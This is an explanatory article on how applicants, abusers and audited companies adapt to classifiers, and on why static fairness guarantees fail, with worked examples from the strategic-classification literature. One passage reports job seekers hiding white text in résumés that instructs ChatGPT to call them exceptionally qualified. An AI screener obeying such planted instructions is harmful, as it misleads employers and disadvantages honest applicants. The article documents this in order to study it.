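# How People, Abusers and Companies Adapt to Fairness and Abuse Classifiers, and Why Fixed Fairness Guarantees Fail

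## Fairness measures and the assumption that people stay the same

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that sorts cases into classes such as accept or reject, allow or block. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets credit, employers to screen job applications, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and online platforms to find spam and abuse. Because these rules can favour one demographic group over another, researchers have devised statistical checks for such bias, and New York City has written one into its hiring law. The usual check takes a set of past cases and counts the rule's errors in each group. The result holds for those cases, but people who know that a classifier will judge them often change what they do, which changes the error counts.

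### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most of these systems begin with a score. A model takes a person's features, meaning recorded facts such as income or past defaults, and returns a number. The institution picks a threshold and gives everyone above it the positive decision. Lenders do this with FICO scores, the American credit scores that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses as its case study. Governments have also used thresholds for welfare. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a poverty index score designed for this purpose, with a threshold that determined eligibility for social programmes. Lowering a threshold gives the positive decision to more people who deserve it, but also to more who don't.

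The truth about a case is its label: this borrower would repay, this message is spam. Setting decisions against labels gives four possible outcomes. A borrower who would repay and gets the loan is a true positive; if the lender refuses, the same borrower is a false negative. A borrower who would default is a false positive with the loan and a true negative without it. The common fairness measures are ratios of these four counts, which an analyst works out for each group separately:

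- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision. Equal selection rates across groups go by the name of demographic parity.
- The true positive rate is the share of cases truly in the positive class that the classifier labels positive.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases truly in the negative class that the classifier labels positive.
- The positive predictive value is the share of positive decisions that are right. Predictive parity holds when a positive decision is right equally often in each group.

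Group fairness requires one or more of these to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro call equal true positive rates equal opportunity, since people who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. If the false positive rates are equal too, they call it equalized odds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls essentially the same condition error rate balance.

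A "positive" decision can help or harm the person it concerns. In lending, it means that the applicant gets a loan. In abuse detection, it means that the platform removes a post or blocks an account, and in the criminal risk scores that Chouldechova studied, it marks a defendant as high-risk. The meaning of a high false positive rate therefore depends on the setting. For a lender, the rate is the share of applicants who would not repay but get loans anyway. For an abuse filter, it is the share of innocent cases that the filter flags, so a group with a higher rate than other groups has a clear reason to complain.

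### A worked example, and an impossibility result

Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants each. 500 applicants in Group A would repay, as would 200 in Group B, so the groups' base rates (the share of each group that is truly in the positive class) are 50% and 20%. The lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
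|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 100 | 160 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 640 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Positive decisions that are right | 80% | 50% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds, but 80% of its loans in Group A go to qualified people, compared with 50% in Group B. The gap arises because Group B has more unqualified people. The lender approves 20% of those 800 people, or 160, which equals the number of qualified members it approves. To achieve predictive parity instead, while keeping the true positive rates the same, the lender must cut the false positives in Group B from 160 to 40. This lowers the false positive rate in Group B to 5%, so an unqualified member of Group A is four times as likely to get a loan as an unqualified member of Group B.

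Chouldechova gives the general relation. With p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group B. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the rule makes no false positives.

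The formula came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. In the county records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ so much, any threshold with predictive parity would produce some imbalance in the errors, so both sides could be correct about the numbers.

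Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 belong to the positive class. The average score of people in the positive class should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people in the negative class. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

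Let p be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of the positive and negative classes, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). Two different values of p can satisfy this only if y is 0 and x is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score meets the conditions approximately, either the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect.

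Selection rates create a further conflict. In the example they are 50% and 32%, and a perfect classifier would widen the gap to 50% and 20%. Hardt, Price and Srebro criticize demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it would rule out such a classifier. They add that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is better suited to employment and admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers.

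Hiring law uses a form of it. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) requires the audit to calculate an impact ratio for each race or ethnicity and sex category, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Group B's impact ratio would be 0.64, below the 0.8 threshold of the "80% rule" in the legal literature, even though the two groups have identical error rates.

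### What the calculations take for granted

Every figure in the example comes from eight counts, four outcomes in each of two groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, true outcomes and group membership, not on what the features are or how people acquired them. This is convenient when a company keeps its formula secret. But the check covers only those counts, which become out of date if people act differently once the rule is in force.

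The assumption is that features, labels and base rates do not depend on the rule. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, identify it in both impossibility results, which treat each group's behaviour as fixed regardless of the rule. If a rule can change base rates, an institution might be able to equalise them, though with drawbacks. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call fairness in a constant environment static fairness, and find that most approaches in the field are static. The assumption predates fairness research, since the standard formulation of machine learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction*, supposes a data source that no model's predictions can affect.

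A strategic response is any change a person makes because of how a classifier will treat them, and even a little of it can make equal error rates unequal. Suppose 100 of the 400 unqualified applicants whom the lender rejected in Group A learn to make their applications look good enough to be approved, and nobody in Group B does. These 100 applicants still would not repay. Group A's false positive rate doubles to 40%, and 67% of its positive decisions are correct. The two groups' error rates are no longer equal, though the lender has not changed the classifier. This kind of response is called gaming, because the applicants change their features without becoming more likely to repay.

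Suppose instead that 100 unqualified members of Group B improve their finances enough that they would repay a loan. This is improvement, a real change in whether they would repay. Group B's base rate rises to 30%. If the error rates stay the same, 63% of loans to its members are repaid, up from 50%. A fairness check on the old records would have missed either change.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls shift exogenous when the classifier doesn't cause it, and gives the example of a hospital whose patient population ages whether or not the hospital uses a model. Endogenous shift is caused by the classifier itself, and prediction under it is called performative prediction. The distinction matters when a classifier is retrained. A hospital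 can retrain its model on older patients without changing how they age, but a lender that retrains its model after people have gamed it gives them a new rule to game.

In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with given features have the same chance of a given outcome as before. In concept shift, that chance changes. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate both with hospital examples in which the model itself causes the shift. A triage system may change which patients turn up, while the same symptoms still indicate the same conditions. This is covariate shift. A model that predicts readmission may prompt follow-up care for the patients it marks as high-risk. If the care works, patients with the same features as before are less likely to be readmitted, which is concept shift.

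Gaming is usually concept shift as well as covariate shift, even though the applicant alters only features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used this for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Suppose 100 children live in homes with many books, and 80 of them are strong students. The parents of another 100 children, of whom 30 are strong students, then buy books. Among children in homes with many books, the share of strong students falls from 80% to 55%. The children's abilities are the same as before, but owning many books now predicts them less well.

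### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem before computer scientists did. The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined its troubled results in a 1975 paper, later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). Central banks in several countries had targeted monetary measures that tracked inflation, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's claim that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

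The result that Goodhart's law describes can have several causes, and some of them don't require anyone to react to the measure. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and ends up with some who are tall but unskilled. This happens because height and skill are only loosely related, even if no player changes in response to the rule. Fairness under strategic response mostly concerns what the same work lists as the adversarial mechanism, in which people with their own aims act on the measure.

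Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues argue that a published classifier can still be useful, although Goodhart's law, read literally, implies that it would be worthless. Changing one's features takes effort or money, and a designer who knows roughly how much can allow for it. They also don't consider secrecy a safe alternative, since details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), argues that performative prediction is more than a restatement of Goodhart's law, because it aims to find models that work well on the data they themselves bring about.

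### Who responds

Four kinds of actor upset the assumption, and they differ in what they want and in whose data they can alter.

People who apply for a loan, a university place or a job want to be accepted, and often the institution would be glad to accept them, so their interests are only partly opposed. Some applicants go beyond polishing their applications and try to trick the software that screens them. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who found a line of white text at the bottom of an engineer's résumé, instructing ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*. That figure counts only the attempts the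 company caught, and doesn't show how many it missed or whether hidden text ever won anyone a job.

Abusers, such as spammers, scammers and people who harass others, want a negative decision from the classifier so that they go undetected. They can disguise a message only so far, because it must still achieve its purpose. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, who tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, point out that a spammer can delete a link to malware, but the message then loses its purpose.

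Reporting a post gives the platform evidence about another user without changing the reporter's own features. The platform may later use that report as a label when it trains its next classifier. A group that files false reports together can therefore get an innocent account blocked and leave a record that makes the account look guilty.

Companies under audit own the classifier, and they adapt to the fairness or safety measure itself. An auditor sees a sample, a test or a public database, and the company may find it easier to change what the auditor sees than how it treats people, especially when supervision is weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 New York State's comptroller judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has been accused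 of changing what outsiders see of its advertising. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes documents in which the company set out to make scam ads "not findable". Meta disputes that reading, and its spokesman Andy Stone told The Blaze that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads from its ad library.

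## How applicants respond to a published rule, and why the burden is unequal

Applicants are the simplest of these actors to model, because each wants to be approved with as little effort and expense as possible. Research on strategic classification models this as a game in which the institution publishes a rule and people then respond to it. The basic results show how an institution can protect itself against gaming and who bears the burden of that protection.

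### The game

Hardt and colleagues set up the game with two players. The institution, which they call Jury, moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives every set of features a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. The applicant, called Contestant, has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). This manipulation cost includes money, effort, knowledge and risk. If a yes is worth 1, the applicant picks the x′ for which

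f(x′) − c(x, x′)

is highest. This choice is the applicant's best response. (In the original paper a no counts as −1, so a yes is worth 2, but the reasoning is the same.)

Applicants whom the rule already accepts have no reason to change anything. A rejected applicant looks for the least burdensome change that would get them accepted, and makes it if the burden is less than 1, the value of being accepted. Nobody changes more than necessary, because scoring above the threshold brings no extra reward.

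The institution wants to judge people correctly as they were before they changed anything, so in the model every response counts as gaming, never as improvement.

### Why a stricter threshold works

Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified, and that raising a score by one unit takes effort equal to 2.5. A yes is worth 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than 1/2.5 = 0.4. If the institution sets its threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.1 or above can reach it, and the 40% of applicants who start between 0.1 and 0.5 get a yes without being qualified.

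The standard defence is to add the 0.4 to the threshold, raising it to 0.9, which only applicants who start at 0.5 or higher can reach. The institution now judges everyone correctly, although many of the scores it sees are inflated.

This works because everyone can improve by the same amount, so the ranking of applicants still holds. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version for "separable costs", where the cost of a change depends on the value of the features a person ends up with minus the value of those they started with. For example, going from 50 books at home to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With such costs, the institution can reduce each applicant's features to a single number and use past cases to find the best threshold on it. The institution can then get as close as it likes to the best accuracy that any published rule could achieve against applicants who respond.

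The best achievable result may still be poor if the number is a weak guide to who is qualified. When costs don't have this form, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. But in the experiments on Brazilian spam reviews, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

The defence also works only if the threshold can be raised far enough. If raising a score by one unit cost only 1.25, applicants could raise theirs by 0.8, and even a threshold of 1, the top of the scale, would admit everyone who started at 0.2 or above.

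### Two groups, two prices

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) study what happens when gaming a rule is easier for one group than for another. The burden they model includes more than fees, because the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poor family than for a rich one, and some applicants have less time or fewer people to advise them. The institution must apply the same rule to everyone, since the law often forbids separate thresholds for groups defined by traits such as race.

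The earlier example can be extended to two groups of the same size with identical scores, where raising a score by one unit costs 2.5 in Group A and 5 in Group B. Members of A can raise their scores by up to 0.4 and members of B by only 0.2, so the correct threshold is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest true score that gets a yes in A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
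| Lowest true score that gets a yes in B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Share of A wrongly admitted | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of B wrongly rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Selection rate in A | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate in B | 50% | 40% | 30% |

No single threshold is right for both groups. At 0.8, the institution wrongly admits the 10% of A with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and wrongly rejects the 10% of B with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 only trades wrongful admissions for wrongful rejections, so the institution still misjudges 10% of all applicants. Outside that range it misjudges more. At 0.6, for instance, it wrongly admits 30% of A and 10% of B.

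A threshold of 0.8 gives a true positive rate of 100% in group A and 80% in group B, and a false positive rate of 20% in A and 0% in B. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, so the impossibility results about unequal base rates don't explain the gap. A check on the original scores would show no difference between the groups.

Hu and colleagues prove that any threshold a sensible institution would choose can err only by admitting unqualified members of the group with lower costs and rejecting qualified members of the group with higher costs. The result also holds for rules that combine many features if costs are linear, in which case applicants spend on whichever feature gains them the most per unit of cost.

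The threshold the institution picks within the range depends on how the cost of each further point changes. In the example, every point costs the same, so the institution has no reason to prefer one threshold to another. If each further point costs more than the last, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the institution picks the threshold that is right for A, and its only mistakes are rejections of qualified members of B. If each further point costs less, it picks the threshold that is right for B. Rising costs seem more natural for something like an exam, where the last few marks are the hardest to gain, but the result is theoretical, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate real applicants' costs.

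### A subsidy that helps only the institution

If B's higher costs cause the problem, paying part of them looks like the obvious remedy. But it can leave B worse off.

At a threshold of 0.7, every qualified member of B gets in. If the institution then pays half of B's costs, members of both groups can raise their scores by up to 0.4, so a threshold of 0.9 judges everyone correctly, and the institution raises it to that level. An applicant from B with a true score of 0.6 used to pay 0.5 to raise her score by 0.1. She now has to raise it by 0.3, and her half of the cost is 0.75. Someone at 0.7, who used to pay nothing, pays 0.5. Nobody in B gains, because the qualified members were already getting in. Group A loses too, since its unqualified members no longer get in and many of the others must raise their scores further. Only the institution can gain. Its error rate falls from 10% to zero,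 which makes the subsidy worthwhile if the institution gives the subsidy's cost little enough weight.

The same subsidy would help B if the threshold had been 0.9 from the start. Qualified members between 0.5 and 0.7 would now get in, and those between 0.7 and 0.9 would pay half as much as before. In the first case, the subsidy harms B because it comes with a higher threshold.

Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist when the institution chooses the subsidy and the threshold together. In their main example, the institution pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold from about 0.40 to 0.55. It judges every member of B correctly before the subsidy but rejects some qualified members afterwards. Its errors fall from 6.4% of all applicants to 2.4%, while no applicant in either group does better than before. They also show that in some cases both groups and the institution would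 prefer that nobody could game the rule.

This paradox can occur, but Hu and colleagues point out that it doesn't always. An institution that wants to help the disadvantaged group can avoid it by paying the subsidy and leaving its standard unchanged.

### What qualified people pay

Error rates leave out part of the harm. At a threshold of 0.9, a qualified member of A with a true score of 0.6 gets the right decision, but has to spend 0.75 to get it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs the social burden. For each qualified person, take the cheapest change that would produce a yes, which is no change at all for those already above the threshold, and average over all qualified people:

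social burden of f = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given that the person is qualified ].

In the two-group example, the burden at a threshold of 0.7 is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. At 0.8 it is 0.225 and 0.45, and at 0.9 it is 0.4 and 0.8. The institution makes the same number of errors at all three thresholds, but the burden on each group is four times as high at 0.9 as at 0.7. If the institution's own interests don't favor any of the three, it therefore has a good reason to choose the lowest.

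Usually the institution has reason to prefer one threshold over another. With Group A alone, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts errors from 40% to zero but raises the burden from zero to 0.4. Milli and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable if looking more qualified takes more effort or money and looking less qualified takes none. Once people respond, a rule can be more accurate than one that ignores gaming only if its threshold is higher, which places a greater burden on qualified applicants. The standard defence's stricter threshold gives the institution its best accuracy, but it also imposes the greatest burden of any threshold worth considering.

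They argue that many institutions should settle somewhere in between. An aid organisation that uses a classifier after a natural disaster has few resources to spare for false claims, but the people who need its help may be least able to produce better evidence of their need.

Raising the threshold also widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. If B's costs are κ times A's and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, which grows with the threshold. In the example, κ is 2, so the gap at each threshold equals A's burden.

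A gap in burden can also appear when everyone faces the same costs. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who isn't a native speaker makes errors anyway, so she looks less qualified than she is and starts further below the threshold. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They assumed a fixed cost per point and calculated the burden for each group. The gap in burden grew as the threshold rose, at every cost they tried. The score difference comes from real records, but the costs are assumed, and the data don't show anyone responding to a threshold.

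The measure includes people who would give up because the change is too expensive. At a threshold of 0.9, a member of B at 0.5 would have to spend 2 for an acceptance worth 1. A measure that subtracted only what people actually spend from what they gain would still show a gap, but the gap wouldn't necessarily grow with the threshold.

### When groups know different parts of the rule

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows exactly what the rule is. In practice, lenders and employers rarely publish their formulas, and some people learn more about them than others. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations, and able students from poor families who don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

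*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who work out a hidden rule from what happened to their friends. The rule is a weighted sum of features. A group can learn the weight of a feature only if its members differ on it. If everyone an applicant knows rents a home, she can't learn from their results how the lender treats homeowners. Each group then puts its effort into the features it understands.

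Unlike in the earlier models, these changes can be real improvements, and the institution picks its weights to maximize total improvement. The resulting rule may not be the most accurate one. In one example, three features contribute to a person's true quality with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third features, the other about the second and third. Publishing the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11. Giving all three features the same weight produces 1.15, because people put more effort into the third feature, which matters least but which both groups can learn about.

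Unequal information alone never makes a group worse off in this model. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, neither group's quality declines, however little their information overlaps, but one may improve much more than the other. If their costs are identical, the difference in improvement can't exceed the distance between the part of the true rule one group can see and the part the other can see. A group's quality can fall only if the groups' costs differ by more than a fixed multiple, for instance when improving one feature lowers another in one group only. This can happen even when the institution is trying to raise that group's quality.

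Bechavod and colleagues ran the model on two public datasets. When they split people in Taiwanese credit records by education, the groups' improvement differed by only 0.05. When they split people in American census records into those from Western countries and everyone else, the difference was 0.66, against a theoretical maximum of 0.89. These results come from simulations that assume people learn within such groups, and the researchers did not ask the borrowers what they knew.

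Information can also be wrong. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give everyone a noisy version of the rule. The effect is easy to see with a single feature whose true weight is θ. Let a change of size Δ cost ½aΔ², where a is smaller for the advantaged group. Someone who takes the signal at face value changes the feature by the signal divided by a. If the noise has variance σ², the average gain in score is θ²/a and the average cost is (θ² + σ²)/2a, which leaves a net benefit of

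(θ² − σ²)/2a.

When σ is larger than θ, people are worse off if they respond to the rule. Those who find it easiest to change lose the most, because they change the most in response to unreliable information. Such information can therefore hurt the advantaged group more.

The gap between groups stays within limits when people weigh the signal against what they already believed, and Avasarala and colleagues find that it is often smallest when the institution reveals only part of its rule. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because among people who take the signal at face value, both groups do best when they know the whole rule. For these people, narrowing the gap by withholding information makes both groups worse off.

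Secrecy can also defeat the institution's own defence. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers an institution that hides its rule but sets it as if applicants knew it, and shows that small errors in their guesses can make the defence fail completely. In the earlier example with a single group and a threshold of 0.9, if everyone believes the threshold is 0.88, applicants who could have reached 0.9 stop at 0.88 and are rejected. Those who already score between 0.88 and 0.9 do nothing because they think they pass, and they are rejected too. The institution turns away everyone with a true score below 0.9, including four fifths of the qualified applicants.

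### Language models in job applications

Much of this now happens in hiring. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality*, cite evidence that a majority of job seekers use AI tools to prepare their applications, while employers increasingly use large language models to screen them. A language model makes a polished application much easier to produce, but the screening models favor text from some AI models over others. If everyone benefited equally, the tools might help applicants whom the effort used to hold back, such as those who aren't native speakers.

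Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human-written one, without being told which was which.

Most models picked their own summaries over human-written ones. After adjusting for length, tone and other signs of quality, the researchers measured a bias of 67% to 82% in the five larger models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The bias is the difference between the two versions' chances of selection, so a model with a bias of 82% picked its own summary about 91 times in 100. Statistical controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people judge 30 pairs each. The models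 still chose their own summaries in cases where the judges thought the human-written one was better. The bias was generally smaller, but still present, when models only polished the existing summary.

Results were less consistent when models' summaries were compared with each other. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Some of the bias against human writing may therefore reflect a style that language models share, as well as a model's ability to recognise its own work.

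Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared in two versions, one with the human summary and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten for interview. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

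Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and LLaMA 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models with little bias of their own and taking a majority vote brought the figures down to 30% and 23%, respectively. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer would also have to trust their judgement of candidates.

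A forced choice between two descriptions of the same person shows how consistent a preference is, but not how much it counts against a real difference between candidates. Pagan and colleagues come closer to measuring this, with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the candidates, in 414,000 evaluations. When the screening model was given only the letter, the highest-scoring writing model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised its candidates' scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the lowest-scoring, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered them by 0.53. With the CV included, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. On the CV alone, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

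The choice of writing model therefore has a modest effect on who gets ahead. In the worst pairing, where strong candidates had weaker letters and moderate candidates had better ones, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the writing model alone. The two models that came last were small enough to run on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues chose them to represent applicants who don't pay for a subscription, but those applicants can also use the free version of a commercial chatbot. Neither study measured which groups of applicants use which models, so the claim that poorer applicants lose out this way is plausible but untested.

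Some evidence from a real labour market suggests that making applications easy to write causes a different problem. Pagan and colleagues report a study by Galdin and Silbert of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. A careful application used to show that a worker was able and interested, because it took effort. Once AI could write one for anybody, employers learned less from it, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. The problem is a lack of room at the top of the scale, because when everyone can score close to the maximum, no threshold separates the qualified from the rest.

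### Cheating or self-presentation

People disagree about whether responses like these are cheating. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as "not dishonest or against the rules", but they still treat it as something the institution should defeat. One can call it cheating because an applicant who raises her score without changing what it measures makes the score less useful for everyone, and may take a place from someone better qualified. The Freelancer.com result supports this view, since improvements in other people's applications hurt able workers.

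Yet most of the people who respond in the game are qualified. With a single group and a threshold of 0.9, the applicants who raise their scores start between 0.5 and 0.9, and all of them are qualified. Unqualified applicants don't try because they can't reach the threshold. With two groups and a threshold of 0.8, three quarters of those who respond in group A are qualified, as are all of those who respond in group B. These qualified applicants raise their scores because the institution has raised its threshold in anticipation of gaming and would reject them if they didn't. Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines solely to improve their scores.

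Some responses make an application more informative. If a careful accountant who isn't a native English speaker has a language model correct her grammar, she removes errors that would have misled the employer about how careful she is. The same help would mislead an employer who was hiring her to write in English. Inventing a job is dishonest, but Xu and colleagues changed only the wording of each résumé's summary and kept the facts fixed, so the screening model was at fault for producing different results for the same person.

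Most of the behaviour in these studies is better described as self-presentation than as cheating. Because it is a normal part of applying, qualified members of Group B must either bear twice the burden of equally qualified members of Group A or be rejected. This inequality would be easier to excuse if the behaviour were cheating, because Group B would only be missing a chance to cheat.

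## When a fairness constraint backfires because people respond

The institutions described so far cared only about accuracy. Many institutions must also keep the gap between groups small, and they usually do this by building the requirement into the classifier's training. In *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) found that once people respond, a classifier trained to be fair can have a larger gap between groups than one trained for accuracy alone. They call this fairness reversal.

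### Two classifiers and a budget

Estornell and colleagues compare two classifiers trained on the same records. The ordinary one maximises accuracy. The fair one maximises

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × U,

where U is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much the institution cares about closing that gap. The results also cover an institution that simply sets a maximum for the gap.

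People then respond to whichever classifier the institution uses. As in the basic game, every response is gaming. Everyone has the same manipulation budget, B, which is the most they will spend to get accepted.

Fairness reversal occurs when the fair classifier has the smaller gap on the original records but is no fairer than the ordinary one at some budget. At a budget of zero, nobody changes anything, so the fair classifier is still fairer. At a very large budget, everyone can get accepted under either classifier and both gaps disappear, so the budgets that matter for reversal are those in between.

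### A worked example

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.8 in Group B. The groups are the same size, and anyone who scores 0.7 or above is qualified. A threshold of 0.7 classifies everyone correctly. It accepts 37.5% of A and 12.5% of B, a gap of 25 percentage points.

Now suppose the institution has to halve the gap, to exactly 12.5 points, using a single threshold. Only thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 do this. A threshold of 0.1 would wrongly accept 69% of all applicants, while 0.9 would wrongly reject 19%, so the institution chooses 0.9. It accepts 12.5% of A and nobody from B.

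| Everyone can raise their score by | Accepted at 0.7 (A / B) | Gap at 0.7 | Accepted at 0.9 (A / B) | Gap at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% / 12.5% | 25 | 12.5% / 0% | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 62.5% / 37.5% | 25 | 37.5% / 12.5% | 25 |
| 0.6 | 100% / 87.5% | 12.5 | 87.5% / 62.5% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 100% | 0 |

If everyone can raise their score by 0.6, anyone who started at 0.1 or above can pass a threshold of 0.7, and anyone who started at 0.3 or above can pass a threshold of 0.9. The threshold that had the smaller gap now has the larger one.

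The row for 0.2 helps to explain why. In that row, the fair threshold accepts exactly the people the ordinary threshold accepted before anyone responded. The institution raised its threshold to narrow the gap, but raising the threshold is also the standard defence against gaming. Its decisions are therefore perfectly accurate again, and the original gap of 25 points returns.

At 0.6, neither threshold works well. The ordinary one wrongly accepts 69% of all applicants and the fair one 50%. The ordinary threshold has the smaller gap mainly because it is closer to accepting everyone, which is a poor reason to prefer it. But the example shows that the guaranteed gap of 12.5 points depended on nobody responding.

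### Why selectivity causes reversal

An institution can narrow a gap by accepting more of the disadvantaged group, which Estornell and colleagues call inclusiveness, or by rejecting more of the advantaged group, which they call selectivity. In their theorems, a fair classifier is more selective if it accepts some, but not all, of the people the ordinary classifier accepts, and no one else. Their main theorem is that if the fair classifier is more selective, there is some budget at which reversal occurs.

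This holds for all three measures of the gap and any number of features, whether the manipulation cost rises with the size of the change or with how much more qualified the change makes a person look.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single score. Gaming only turns rejections into acceptances, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original scores. As the gaming budget grows, both effective thresholds fall, with the fair one always above the ordinary one. The ordinary threshold reaches the bottom first, where it accepts everyone and has no gap between groups. The fair threshold is then still passing through levels the ordinary one has already left, and it produces the same gaps the ordinary one produced there.

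Selectivity is enough to cause reversal. To prove that reversal happens only with selectivity, you also have to assume that as the threshold rises, the error rate falls and then rises, while the gap rises and then falls. Estornell and colleagues found roughly this pattern for most of the features they examined, including scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, as a predictor of passing the bar exam.

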